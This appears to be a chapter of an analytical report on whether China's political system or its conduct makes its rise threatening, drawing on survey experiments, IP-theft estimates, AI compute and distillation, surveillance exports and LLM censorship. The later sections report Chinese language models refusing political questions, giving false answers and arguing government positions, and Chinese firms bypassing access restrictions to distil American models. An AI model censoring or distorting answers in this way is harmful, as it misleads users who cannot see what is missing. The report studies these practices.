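In later experiments, Tomz and Weeks also varied whether the country respected human rights, and this mattered much more than whether it was a democracy. Western publics may care more about how a government treats its people than about how it comes to power. If so, a China that freed its political prisoners but held no elections might gain much of the trust that a democratic China would.

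### The same question in China

Bell and Quek (2018), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, found this reluctance in China too, where it should be missing if people acquire it by living in a democracy. They put a very similar scenario to a large sample of the Chinese public. Support for China joining an attack was 38.8 percent when the target was not a democracy and 32.9 percent when it was, a gap of about six points, roughly half the size of the British and American ones. An alliance with China made about as much difference, but a high level of trade made almost none. This suggests that if trade prevents wars, it does not do so by making the public friendlier to trading partners.

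The result is awkward for explanations of the democratic peace based on the values of democratic citizens, since citizens of an autocracy seem to share some of those values. Democracies may instead behave differently because elected governments have to respond to public opinion. If so, a democratic China would be less likely to attack other democracies, because its citizens' existing reluctance to do so would have more influence on policy. But their other opinions would also have more influence, including the nationalist ones that worry Fei-Ling Wang.

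Chinese respondents may also mean something different by "democracy", since the Chinese government calls its own system one. Bell and Quek checked this by looking separately at people with more exposure to foreign ideas, such as those who spoke a foreign language. The gap was no larger in most of these groups, and it was only about one point among people who had been abroad in the past year. A Western idea of democracy therefore doesn't seem to produce the result, though we can't tell from this check what does.

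Perhaps respondents take "democracy" to mean a respectable country. Other researchers tried to separate the two meanings by also varying whether the United Nations had approved the attack, and they called the countries A and B so that respondents wouldn't be judging their own government. Regime type made a difference of under three points among Chinese respondents and nearly eight among Brazilians, and UN approval mattered more in both countries. The Chinese reluctance is therefore small and depends on the scenario.

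China Leadership Monitor also questions whether people in China answer political surveys honestly, since they don't know who is asking or whether the government can see their replies. An experiment is less vulnerable to this problem than an ordinary poll, because the difference between the groups stays the same if everyone shifts their answers towards the official line by the same amount.

*Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War* reports an experiment about Taiwan, the democracy that China is most likely to attack, rather than a hypothetical target. Information about Russia's invasion modestly raised Chinese support for using force, and information about the West's military response lowered it again. The information about the military response reduced support for an outright invasion of Taiwan but hardly affected support for milder military pressure. Information about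 Western economic sanctions changed opinion only marginally. The likely resistance therefore affected opinion while the target's political system stayed the same.

### Judging an autocracy by its conduct

The experiment in *Can Rising Powers Reassure?* (Powers and Strange, 2023) was closer to the Chinese case than a scenario about a country building its first bomb, which is not necessarily a rising power. It described a fast-growing country that was "not a democracy" and would be much more powerful in 25 years. Powers and Strange ran the experiment in 2021 with 813 staff members of American foreign-policy think tanks and advocacy groups and 551 members of the public who had volunteered for online research.

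Everyone read that the country was giving aid and investing abroad on a large scale. In one version, it coordinated with other donors, checked whether ordinary people benefited, hired local workers and published where the money went. In the other, it did none of this, and the money helped a few powerful people. The table shows the percentage who agreed with each statement.

| Statement about the rising power | Experts, good conduct | Experts, bad conduct | Public, good conduct | Public, bad conduct |
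|---|---|---|---|---|
| It threatens US national security | 30 | 56 | 26 | 43 |
| It will change international rules in ways that hurt the US | 43 | 71 | 37 | 56 |
| It should have more influence in major economic institutions | 63 | 39 | 41 | 25 |

Powers and Strange also varied what the country's leaders said. Some readers learned that the leaders were satisfied with their influence in the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, and others that they were demanding more. Statements of satisfaction reduced the share of people who saw the country as a threat by about 15 points among both experts and the public when its aid was good, but made no measurable difference when its aid was bad. The leaders' statements did not make either group more willing to give the country influence.

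These results count against the view that people in a declining state will fear any rising power whatever it does. They also show that an autocracy can reassure Americans without changing its political system. But they don't show that conduct matters more than regime type, because Powers and Strange never described a democracy. Their 27-point effect among experts isn't comparable to the 11 points that Tomz and Weeks found among Americans, because the questions were different and several sentences about bad behaviour are a stronger treatment than a line about elections. The lack of a common unit for such treatments makes the comparative version of the claim hard to test.

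Han, Han and Zhang (2025), in *How China's Multilateral Engagement Shapes Threat Perception Amid Rising Authoritarianism*, tested regime and conduct together in an experiment that named China. Americans who read only a report about China's contributions to bodies linked to the United Nations saw China as less threatening. The effect disappeared when the report came with a video clip about China's authoritarianism. They argue that people who have the regime in mind interpret the same contributions as an attempt to undermine the international order from within.

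Powers and Strange's respondents also knew they were judging an autocracy, yet good conduct still reassured them. The scenario they read mentioned the regime type in a few words and left the country unnamed, whereas the video was vivid and concerned a government Americans already had opinions about. Regime type may therefore block reassurance most when people are actively thinking about it, as they would be in a crisis over Taiwan or after a crackdown in Hong Kong. This would make it harder for China than for a democracy to earn trust by behaving well.

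### Who feels threatened, and what reassures them

Judgments of a rising power also depend on who makes them. In *The Elusive Consensus*, Lin and Ralston (2026) surveyed 1,270 American foreign-policy experts and 1,931 members of the public in December 2022. They asked them to rate, from 0 to 6, how much the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of ports, railways and other projects abroad, threatened American interests.

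Current and former policymakers rated the Chinese initiative about a point more threatening than think-tank researchers, academics or the public did, whose average ratings were close to neutral. Republicans felt more threatened than Democrats, by 0.28 points among the public and 1.05 among policymakers. Security specialists in think tanks rated the threat about half a point higher than their colleagues did, while East Asia specialists rated it 0.3 to 0.4 points lower than other experts did. Policymakers may know something the others do not, or their work may train them to look for threats. All these people were judging the same initiative by the same government, so China's regime type cannot explain why they disagreed.

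Lin and Ralston then tested three ways China might reassure Americans. All respondents read that the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, had called concerns about the initiative in Africa overstated. Some also read one of three reasons.

| China's message | Who reacted | Change in perceived threat, 0–6 scale |
|---|---|---|
| It is waiving and restructuring African debts | Think-tank researchers | Down 0.50 |
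| Africa and the United States can both benefit | Republican experts, security experts and East Asia experts | Down about 0.5 |
| The United States invests in Africa too, so criticism is hypocritical | Policymakers and the public | Up about 0.23 |

No message reassured the policymakers. The appeal to fairness backfired, perhaps because Americans who do not see China as an equal hear a demand for equal treatment as a challenge. This is worrying because Chinese officials often make that appeal. A democratic China would probably make it too, since any country that has caught up is likely to want the same rights as the leading power.

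The smaller results need some caution. Testing three messages on many subgroups will produce a few differences by chance, and a question about foreign infrastructure only partly measures how people see China. Lin and Ralston also mention more recent polling that suggests Americans have become more open to cooperating with China. Xi Jinping has governed throughout, so a change of regime cannot explain this shift.

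*The Ideological Peace* (2026) draws on four survey experiments in two countries and finds that people feel less threatened by a foreign country that shares their left-wing or right-wing views. They are also less willing to impose sanctions on it or use force against it. This effect is in addition to the effect of shared democracy. Free elections in China would therefore not reassure all Americans equally, and how reassured they felt could change whenever either country elected a new government.

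### How people outside the United States judge China

*China's Influence in Asia* (Xi and Primiano, 2020) analysed a 2014 survey of 11,551 people in nine Asian countries and territories. Because the survey was observational, it can show which opinions are correlated but not whether one causes another. Of those who gave an opinion, 62 percent thought China's influence on their country was positive. The share ranged from 93 percent in Thailand to 30 percent in Mongolia, and was above half in Malaysia and the Philippines, which both have territorial disputes with China.

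Xi and Primiano argue that people in the region care more about the economic opportunities China offers than about its political system. Respondents who wanted their country to follow China's model of development were 18 percentage points more likely to see China's influence as positive. But only about one in ten chose that model, which could mean political stability and strong government as well as growth. The survey therefore supports the economic explanation less directly than it might seem to.

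Regime type also has a larger role in the analysis than the study's abstract suggests. Among the respondents most committed to democratic principles, those who thought China was completely democratic were 29 points more likely to see its influence as positive than those who thought it completely undemocratic. The abstract describes such people as an exception, but the analysis finds some link between the two opinions for 86 percent of respondents. The link could also run the other way, because people who already like China may be more willing to call it democratic.

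The Chinese government can also change these opinions. Daniel Mattingly and colleagues ran an experiment in 19 countries on six continents, published as *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (2025). More than 6,000 people took part, according to CSIS's *Chinese State Media Abroad More Effective Than Expected*. According to Domino Theory's *Chinese Messaging More Effective Than America's*, one group watched nature videos, a second watched four videos from Chinese state television, a third watched four from American government broadcasters, and a fourth watched two from each country.

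In a survey experiment, 54 percent of people who saw Chinese videos preferred China's political model to America's, compared with 16 percent of those who saw nature videos (The Diplomat, 2024). The Chinese videos strengthened the belief that the Communist Party delivers growth, stability and competent leadership. Poliscidata's *How Chinese State Media Sells the 'China Model' Around the World* reports that when people saw messages from both governments, the Chinese ones were more persuasive.

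The effect is very large for four short videos, but it probably overstates their influence in ordinary life, because the participants watched what the researchers gave them and answered straight afterwards, whereas most people can ignore Chinese state television. Still, the experiment supports Gunitsky's idea that people abroad are drawn to a system that seems to work.

### When fear becomes dangerous

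These studies all measure what people fear or admire, which can differ greatly from what is dangerous. Around 1990, many Americans saw democratic Japan as a greater threat than the Soviet Union. Viewers in the 19-country experiment became more favourable to one-party rule, but their change of opinion did not make it safer to live under. If repression spreads partly through admiration, people who no longer fear it may be more vulnerable to it. Respondents also risk nothing by endorsing a hypothetical air strike. None of the experiments varied both the regime and the strength of a country about to overtake the respondents' own, which would be necessary to test the conditional version.

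Fear of conflict can nevertheless cause it. Powers and Strange cite the political scientist Andrew Kydd's term "mistaken mistrust" for cases in which a powerful state treats a contented rising power as hostile. The earlier example of two states sharing a prize shows how this could lead to war. The declining state attacked because fighting was worth 1.3 to it, while peace was worth only 1 today and 0.2 tomorrow.

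Suppose the rising state is in fact contented and would leave it 0.5 tomorrow. Peace would then be worth 1.5, and the declining state would have no reason to attack. But its leaders cannot see this, and believe only with probability *p* that their rival is contented. To them, peace is worth

1 + 0.5*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 1.2 + 0.3*p*,

which exceeds 1.3 only if *p* is above one third. If they think the chance is one in four, they attack a country that would have treated them well.

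Powers and Strange's results suggest that good conduct raises *p*, and Han and colleagues found that a reputation for authoritarianism may cancel the gain. A rising autocracy could therefore face a higher risk of war than an equally contented democracy, even if both would behave identically once strong. Nathan's account of relations between China and the United States implies the same.

The leaders of the declining state can also be wrong about *p* for reasons that have little to do with their rival. Lin and Ralston cite Jeffrey Friedman's research on national security officials, who tended to be far too confident in their judgements. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true only 58 percent of the time.

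## How much China's copying and technological catch-up matter by themselves

Much of the American alarm about China concerns its technology rather than its government. In 2018, the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) found that Beijing pressed foreign companies to hand over technology, restricted the terms on which they licensed it, directed Chinese firms to buy foreign companies for their technology, and supported hacking of American companies. Washington responded with tariffs. According to USTR's *2026 Special 301 Report*, the agency's 2024 review found that the practices had continued and some had worsened.

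### The case that catch-up is the problem

Forced technology transfer usually works by making access to the Chinese market conditional on sharing technology. In *Does Technology Transfer from the US to China harm American firms* (2021), Menaldo and Wittstock, two political scientists at the University of Washington, describe the complaints and dispute most of them. Foreign firms have had to form joint ventures that exposed their trade secrets to Chinese partners. Critics also accuse regulators of collecting secrets during reviews and passing them to Chinese competitors. In 2020, China replaced its joint-ownership laws and promised Washington that it would stop pressing companies for technology. In October 2025, the Office of the US Trade Representative opened an investigation into whether China had kept its promises.

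Subsidies make the losses worse. Chinese exporters have had cheap credit and land, tax breaks and large government contracts. Critics whom Menaldo and Wittstock cite argue that America loses production to China, and that Chinese firms then undercut the American companies that paid for the research. In industries where a few firms earn most of the profit, a company that loses its sales also loses the money for its next research. China's size adds to the problem. Menaldo and Wittstock concede that if only one percent of Chinese students in the United States stole technology, that would be more cases than South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong produced together.

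Some of the copying has been military. In 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty to helping hackers steal files on the American C-17 transport plane and the F-22 and F-35 fighters. China also bought a licence from Russia in the 1990s to assemble Su-27 fighters, then built its own version without permission. Russia complained, but in 2015 it agreed to sell China the newer Su-35. Russia, which was not a democracy either, tolerated the copying because it wanted the sales and did not expect to fight China.

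Lost revenue hurts a country, but it is not one of the four harms that make a rising power unsafe. A country can lose billions of dollars in sales without facing war, threats or repression. Stolen fighter designs, however, add directly to a state's power, as do subsidised industries that can make ships, drones and chips for the military. The case against catch-up is therefore strongest when it concerns military strength, though the public argument is mostly about money.

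### What the estimates of theft measure

American politicians often put China's theft of intellectual property at $200 billion to $600 billion a year. *The Mirage of China's I.P. Theft*, a polemical article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, finds that none of the studies behind such figures counted stolen technology.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated that counterfeit trade was worth $200 billion in 2005. It used customs seizures to estimate how likely each country was to export fakes and how likely each type of product was to be fake. This gave only relative amounts, so to get a dollar figure the OECD had to assume what share of the most commonly faked goods was counterfeit. It considered 20 percent for clothing, leather goods and tobacco from Asia, decided this was too high, tried 5 percent and settled on 10 percent as a ceiling. A different assumption would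 have changed the total roughly in proportion. The goods were mostly things like trainers, watches and handbags, which have little to do with China's progress in advanced technology.

The US International Trade Commission estimated that American firms lost $48.2 billion to intellectual property infringement in China in 2009, but the range was $14.2 billion to $90.5 billion. Reason objects that the firms relied on guesses from industry associations, which had an interest in high estimates.

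However, Reason goes too far in suggesting that the headline figures are all about trainers. The upper figure of $600 billion comes from the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property, a private group, and includes as much as $540 billion for trade secrets. That part is based on a study by the accountants PwC and an anti-piracy organisation, which estimated trade secret theft at 1 to 3 percent of American output. They had no count of thefts, so they based their estimate on the size of other hidden activities, such as tax evasion and corruption. It also covers theft by people of every nationality, including Americans.

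Even a perfect count of copies would overstate the loss, because most people who pay $30 for a fake Rolex would never have bought a real one. But the cost of stolen trade secrets could be large. Companies often keep quiet about thefts to protect their share price or their business in China, and some never discover them. Nobody has a reliable figure, so the estimates can't show whether copying matters more or less than the political system.

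### Who gains and who loses

Menaldo and Wittstock argue that most technology reaches China through voluntary deals. In 2019 China paid foreigners more than $34 billion to use their intellectual property, about 23 percent of it to the United States. Its payments to Americans grew 25-fold between 1999 and 2019, while its economy grew about fivefold. Foreign companies brought a tenth of the patent infringement cases in China between 2006 and 2011 and won more than 70 percent of them.

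They also think theft is a poor substitute for a licence, because blueprints leave out much of what engineers know. A licence can bring training, introductions to suppliers and sometimes the inventor's own staff. When Spain industrialised in the 1960s, its firms bought a great deal of this help along with their patent licences. A firm that steals blueprints has to work out the rest alone, which is slow and expensive.

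On Menaldo and Wittstock's account, the winners include American companies that own patents or sell in China, their suppliers, and consumers who get cheaper phones. The clearest losers are factory workers. Menaldo and Wittstock cite an estimate that Chinese import competition eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011, many of them in towns that were slow to recover. But those losses came from trade with China in general, and most would have occurred even if every Chinese factory had paid for its designs. Menaldo and Wittstock see the quarrel over patents largely as a fight over how to divide a gain between inventors, who want strong protection, and manufacturers, who want it weak.

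Menaldo and Wittstock's argument relies heavily on the fact that nobody forces American companies to enter China. But a company's managers may accept losing a technology in ten years in return for profits now, even though the loss also harms other American firms and the armed forces, which have no say in the decision. Menaldo and Wittstock admit that there may be problems in semiconductors, AI and biotechnology that their totals don't show. They accept export bans on the most sensitive technology but otherwise leave national security out of their calculation. Their study answers the complaint about lost money well but hardly addresses the one about power.

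### How an autocracy reached the frontier

Copying can bring a country close to the leader but not past it, and China is now ahead in several industries. Lind (2025) reports in *How China achieved innovation without freedom* that China has more than 80 percent of the world's capacity to make solar equipment, and that one Chinese company, DJI, has more than 70 percent of the commercial drone market. China also awards more doctorates in science and engineering than any other country. According to Menaldo and Wittstock, Huawei, the telecommunications company that critics most often accuse of theft, spent over $15 billion on research in 2018, more than all but three other companies in the world.

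Access to foreign knowledge was not enough by itself. Reason describes how China under Mao collected 11,000 scientific periodicals and more than five million patents, yet made little technological progress until the market reforms that followed his death. Still, firms that later became inventive may have needed copying to get started. Cisco, Motorola and T-Mobile all accused Huawei of taking their secrets, and nobody can say how well Huawei would have done without any secrets it did take.

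Samuel Huntington called the autocrat's choice between tight control and innovation the "king's dilemma", because a ruler who loosens control risks losing power. Many Western scholars concluded that an autocracy could not advance as far technologically as China has. This idea was comforting for other countries because it implied that China would stay behind if the party kept tight control, and would probably have become freer if it caught up.

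Lind argues that China's leaders escaped the dilemma through what she calls smart authoritarianism, partly by learning from Singapore. They opened the parts of society that innovation needs and kept control of the rest. She writes for Chatham House that they let students, scientists and businesspeople travel, welcomed foreign investment, and allowed private companies and better universities to grow under party oversight. Censors often slow access to unwelcome information or bury it under other material instead of banning it. Officials use surveillance to stop dissent early, and they sometimes hire thugs to intimidate people so that the party can deny responsibility.

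In 2025 China entered the top ten of the Global Innovation Index, ahead of Germany, France and Japan. Lind does not claim that autocracies innovate better than democracies, and she notes that Xi's crackdown on technology companies, which began in 2020, destroyed a great deal of wealth. She treats the crackdown and the loosening since 2023 as parts of the same model, because the party cares about survival as well as growth. Her theory is hard to refute because it fits both tightening and loosening. But China's example is enough to show that an autocracy can reach the technological frontier.

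The conditional version of the claim is that the danger is greatest when a state is both repressive and powerful. Under the king's dilemma, that would rarely happen, because repression would keep a state weak. On Lind's account, other countries can no longer expect repression to slow China down enough to keep them safe, or growth to make it democratic.

### How close China is in AI

In late 2026 the best open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) lists GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 among the latest. They are some months behind the best American models. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek put the gap at about three to six months in October.

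China is much further behind in computing capacity. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of the country's largest AI sites for the research group Epoch AI. They counted the cooling units in satellite images to work out how much electricity the computers could use, then combined this with Huawei's chip sales to estimate how many chips the site held. By their estimate, the site could do the work of about 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. That is roughly 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

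The true figure for the Chinese site could be between 36,000 and 141,000, but even 141,000 would be only about an eighth of Colossus 2's figure. Cottier and Bye found just two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed this one, and they expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

Chips are a bigger problem for China than buildings or electricity. Everlyn and colleagues count more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States, a little over twice as much. Somala and Bye, also of Epoch AI, estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026) that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

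Chinese firms have had more computing power than these figures suggest, because they also smuggled in Nvidia chips and rented others abroad. Parekh reports that rented chips were vital to training Kimi K3, and that a new American licensing rule now restricts renting them. Even so, a country this short of chips would probably have models more than a few months behind, unless its developers were unusually efficient or had help from the leading country's work.

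### Training on American answers

American officials think *distillation* has helped Chinese AI developers. In distillation, a developer puts questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model on the answers. The student gains some of the teacher's skills at a much lower cost. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents on the practice. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original research.

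In January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. In September 2026, the FBI and two other American agencies issued a joint warning about "aggressive, malicious" distillation on an industrial scale. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that the agencies named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and said the firms had bypassed access restrictions in several ways, "likely with Chinese government awareness". According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), the agencies accused six firms in all and Anthropic separately blamed seven Chinese laboratories, but neither measured how much distillation had contributed to Chinese AI overall.

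Beijing rejected the accusations. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes the Commerce Ministry's reply that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use. In July, Beijing had accused American firms of training on Chinese models (*Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

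The Chinese reply is partly right. AsiaOne notes that distillation is legal and common elsewhere, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing ones. A developer who evades those restrictions breaks a contract, which is less serious than hacking but still not normal business. The documents Reuters reviewed also show Beijing encouraging distillation in general, without telling companies to distil American models.

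An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people who knew how Chinese developers worked disagreed, and gave as much credit to engineering, algorithms and data. DeepSeek's researchers thought the gap might grow to nine months if they lost all access to American models' answers, which would make distillation worth about three to six months. This is an internal guess that reached the public third-hand. If it is about right, copying explains much of why China is so close behind, but China would still have the world's second-strongest AI industry without copying.

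### What Washington does about other countries that copy

Other countries also copy American products and ideas, so how the US government treats them can help show what it objects to in China's case. Every year USTR lists trading partners that it thinks protect intellectual property badly. The 2026 list has 26 partners in three categories, and the table compares five of them.

| Trading partner | Political system | Place on the 2026 list | Economy compared with America's | Security relationship with Washington |
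|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | One-party state | Priority Foreign Country, the worst category | About 2 percent | Partner, not an ally |
| China | One-party state | Priority Watch List | About two thirds | Military rival |
| India | Contested elections, weakened checks | Priority Watch List | About one seventh | Partner, not an ally |
| Chile | Democracy | Priority Watch List | About 1 percent | Friendly |
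| European Union | Mostly democracies | Watch List | About two thirds | Mostly NATO allies |

USTR calls India "one of the world's most challenging major economies" for intellectual property, and complains about its limits on drug patents, its slow trademark office and its online piracy. Being listed in USTR's report carries no immediate penalty, as The Wire's *USTR Report Flags India's Drug Patent Rules* (2026) explains. Despite these complaints, the American company General Electric agreed in 2023, with Washington's support, to make fighter-jet engines in India and share much of the technology. In 2025 the two governments signed a ten-year defence agreement. The United States also put 50 percent tariffs on many Indian goods that year, but half of the rate was a penalty for buying Russian oil.

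India is not a clean test of regime type, because V-Dem now classes it as an electoral autocracy. Vietnam is a better comparison with China, since both are one-party Communist states. Vietnam is also the first country in thirteen years that USTR has put in its worst category, a decision USTR says it made "solely" because of intellectual property. But Washington lifted its ban on selling arms to Vietnam in 2016 and agreed to a closer partnership in 2023, largely because the United States and Vietnam both worry about China. Neither one-party rule nor weak protection of intellectual property was enough to make Vietnam an adversary.

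Economic size doesn't explain the difference either. The European Union's economy is about as large as China's, and American companies compete with European ones in aircraft, cars and medicines. The lack of an alliance doesn't explain it, since India and Vietnam are not allies. Military rivalry is the best explanation. It would also explain why USTR stopped reviewing Ukraine after Russia invaded. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Vietnam Could Face Section 301 Probe over IPR Concerns* notes that Ukraine was on the Priority Watch List in 2021. However, regime type may be one of the causes of the rivalry, as Friedberg and Nathan argue in different ways, so this comparison doesn't show that regime type is irrelevant.

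China's offences also differ from India's. USTR accuses China, but not India, of state-backed hacking and forced technology transfer. China and Hong Kong also accounted for more than 87 percent of the value of the fakes that American customs officers seized in the 2025 fiscal year. Washington may therefore treat China more harshly partly because China's conduct is worse.

China's political system probably contributes to that conduct. USTR complains that party officials interfere in court cases, and that rules issued in March 2025 let the government retaliate against foreigners who use patent disputes to "contain" China. Independent courts would give foreign companies a better chance of winning such cases. But India, Chile and the European Union are on the list even though their courts face less political control. A democratic China would probably be on it too, and USTR would probably complain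 less about hacking and party interference but just as much about the price of medicines.

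## What China's exported AI systems carry abroad

China exports AI as well as copying it. If those exports carry features of its political system, China's technological catch-up could spread repression to countries that Beijing never threatened. Chinese surveillance systems and language models are already widely used abroad. The surveillance systems give governments new means of control, and the language models, which power chatbots, may give answers shaped by Chinese censorship.

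### Who buys Chinese surveillance AI

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) compile the most detailed record of the surveillance trade. They started from a think tank's bibliography, searched the websites and press coverage of nearly 2,900 surveillance companies, and had assistants check each deal. They counted 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, mainly for facial recognition. Chinese firms led with 250 deals but did not dominate the trade, as US firms made 215.

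The two countries had different customers. The table shows the average number of deals per buying country among the world's 100 largest economies. A mature democracy here is a country that scores at least 7 on the Polity scale.

| Seller | Deals per mature democracy | Deals per weak democracy or autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |

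Mature democracies made more than twice as many deals as other countries, probably because they are richer. But China supplied about a quarter of the deals in weak democracies and autocracies, compared with 9 percent in mature democracies.

Wealth or distance, rather than politics, could explain part of this difference. Beraja and colleagues adjusted for both, and compared surveillance AI with other advanced products such as robots and genetic technology. China sold those other products to democracies and autocracies alike. The chance that it had sold a country any surveillance AI was about 22 percentage points higher for weak democracies and autocracies, though the margin of error runs from about 2 to 42 points. American surveillance AI exports showed no such pattern.

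The difference does not seem to come from Chinese aid, since countries that received more of it were no more likely to buy. Restrictions on such sales by the American companies IBM, Microsoft and Google do not seem to explain it either, because American exports already favoured mature democracies before the first restriction in 2018. American firms might also keep quiet about deals with dictators, but the results hardly changed when Beraja and colleagues left the United States out of the comparison.

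China's advantage is also specific to surveillance. After accounting for how widely each country sells other advanced products, China was about 17 percentage points more likely than the United States to have sold surveillance AI to a given country. Subsidies and the way China is governed both help explain this. In earlier research, Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police forces bought facial recognition partly to suppress unrest, and that the contracts gave companies access to government data, such as street-camera footage, that they could use to train better systems. Firms that won these contracts became more likely to export.

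In this industry, political control supplied both the customers and the data, contrary to the assumption in Huntington's "king's dilemma" that such control holds innovation back. The political system here produced some of the state's power, although the conditional version of the claim treats the two as separate factors.

### Whether the cameras cause repression

Autocracies and weak democracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in a year when protests and other unrest were one standard deviation higher. These estimates are only just distinguishable from zero. But the same governments did not buy more American surveillance AI or other advanced Chinese technology in such years, though they did buy more Chinese weapons.

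Elections also got worse in the countries that bought most during unrest. Beraja and colleagues scored elections on whether the opposition could run freely, the media were biased, voting was peaceful and monitors attended, and compared 2005 to 2007 with the years around 2020. Of the 21 weak democracies and autocracies that bought more than the typical amount during unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. With so few countries, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 11 percent of the time.

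None of this proves that the exports caused the decline, because governments chose to buy them. A government that has decided to suppress its opponents will probably arrest activists, rig elections and buy surveillance cameras within the same few years, and its elections would get worse even if the cameras didn't work. Beraja and colleagues suggest that the purchases and the decline may be "joint outcomes" of a move towards political control. If so, Gunitsky's idea that a rising state strengthens regimes like its own describes only part of what happened, because much of the initiative came from the buyers.

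When weak democracies and autocracies bought American surveillance AI during unrest, the estimated decline in their elections was about as large as for purchases from China, though less certain. If the technology caused the decline, its Chinese origin may not have mattered much. A better test would use a change in supply unrelated to the buyers' intentions, such as an export ban that happened to affect only some governments.

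There is some direct evidence that suppliers can help rulers against their opponents. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. But stopping Chinese sales would protect those opponents only if their governments could not buy similar systems elsewhere, and firms in 36 countries export surveillance AI.

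### What Chinese language models leave out

Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image or undermines its unity. *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) describes a 2024 technical standard under which a model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set that it ought to answer. Companies also have commercial reasons for caution. Shares in the Chinese firm iFlytek fell by nearly 10 percent one day in 2023 after its model produced text calling Mao Zedong "narrow-minded".

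*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested how much of this control appears in the models' answers. The study asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases a hundred times each. Many questions concerned protests, dissidents or subjects whose Wikipedia pages Beijing had blocked, and 30 covered less sensitive topics.

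When Pan and Xu asked their questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of them, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 3 percent.

Users who get a false answer may not realize that information is missing, as they would after a refusal. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology. But the Chinese models BaiChuan and ChatGLM were completely inaccurate only about 8 percent of the time, within the GPT models' range. Errors are therefore a less reliable sign of censorship than refusals, and some are probably ordinary mistakes.

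Chinese models might differ from American ones because they learned from different text, or because their developers had less money and computing power. Pan and Xu checked the first explanation by asking the questions in English. The models refused less often, but the gap between Chinese and American models remained much larger than the gap between languages. The gap between Chinese and American models narrowed on less sensitive topics, where a shortage of money or computing power should have mattered just as much.

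The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before the 2023 rules took effect, and it refused least often of the four Chinese models. This is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, though ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain it. Pan and Xu caution that they cannot establish that regulation caused the difference, because they only compared existing models. Censorship is still the best explanation of the whole pattern, even if the training text contributed.

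The restrictions sometimes affect harmless subjects. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao. Besides refusing to answer, a model can argue the government's case. *DeepSeek for healthcare* describes DeepSeek supporting the suppression of parents who had protested over lead poisoning in Shaanxi province, and justifying limits on press coverage as a way to prevent "unnecessary social panic".

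### What remains after foreign developers adapt the models

These restrictions matter abroad only if people there use the models, and many do. By August 2025, users had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models about 440 million times. Developers can train such a model further and release it as their own. Ito and Takaguchi found 19 models that six Japanese companies had built this way from Qwen or DeepSeek. Some of these models were officially registered as "domestic base models" in projects run by Japan's economy ministry and a national research agency.

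Ito and Takaguchi then put 300 questions from a Chinese test set to 25 models. The Chinese models refused or hedged 40.7 percent of the time, compared with an average of 11.7 percent for four Japanese derivatives and 5.8 percent for four versions of Meta's Llama. Two of the Japanese derivatives never refused or hedged, one did so 11 percent of the time, and one did so 35.7 percent, almost as often as the Chinese models. One derivative called the Uyghur independence movement "illegal, violent and destructive", and another called Taiwan an inseparable part of China.

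Some of the refusals would be reasonable anywhere, such as the refusal to explain how to use false information to stir up support for Uyghur independence. Ito and Takaguchi also asked their questions in Chinese, although most customers of a Japanese company would write in Japanese. Their figures therefore probably overstate what a typical Japanese user would notice. Two of the derivatives never refused, which suggests that developers can remove much of the political content. But all four derivatives had received extra training on Japanese text, so Ito and Takaguchi could not tell why those two differed from the others.

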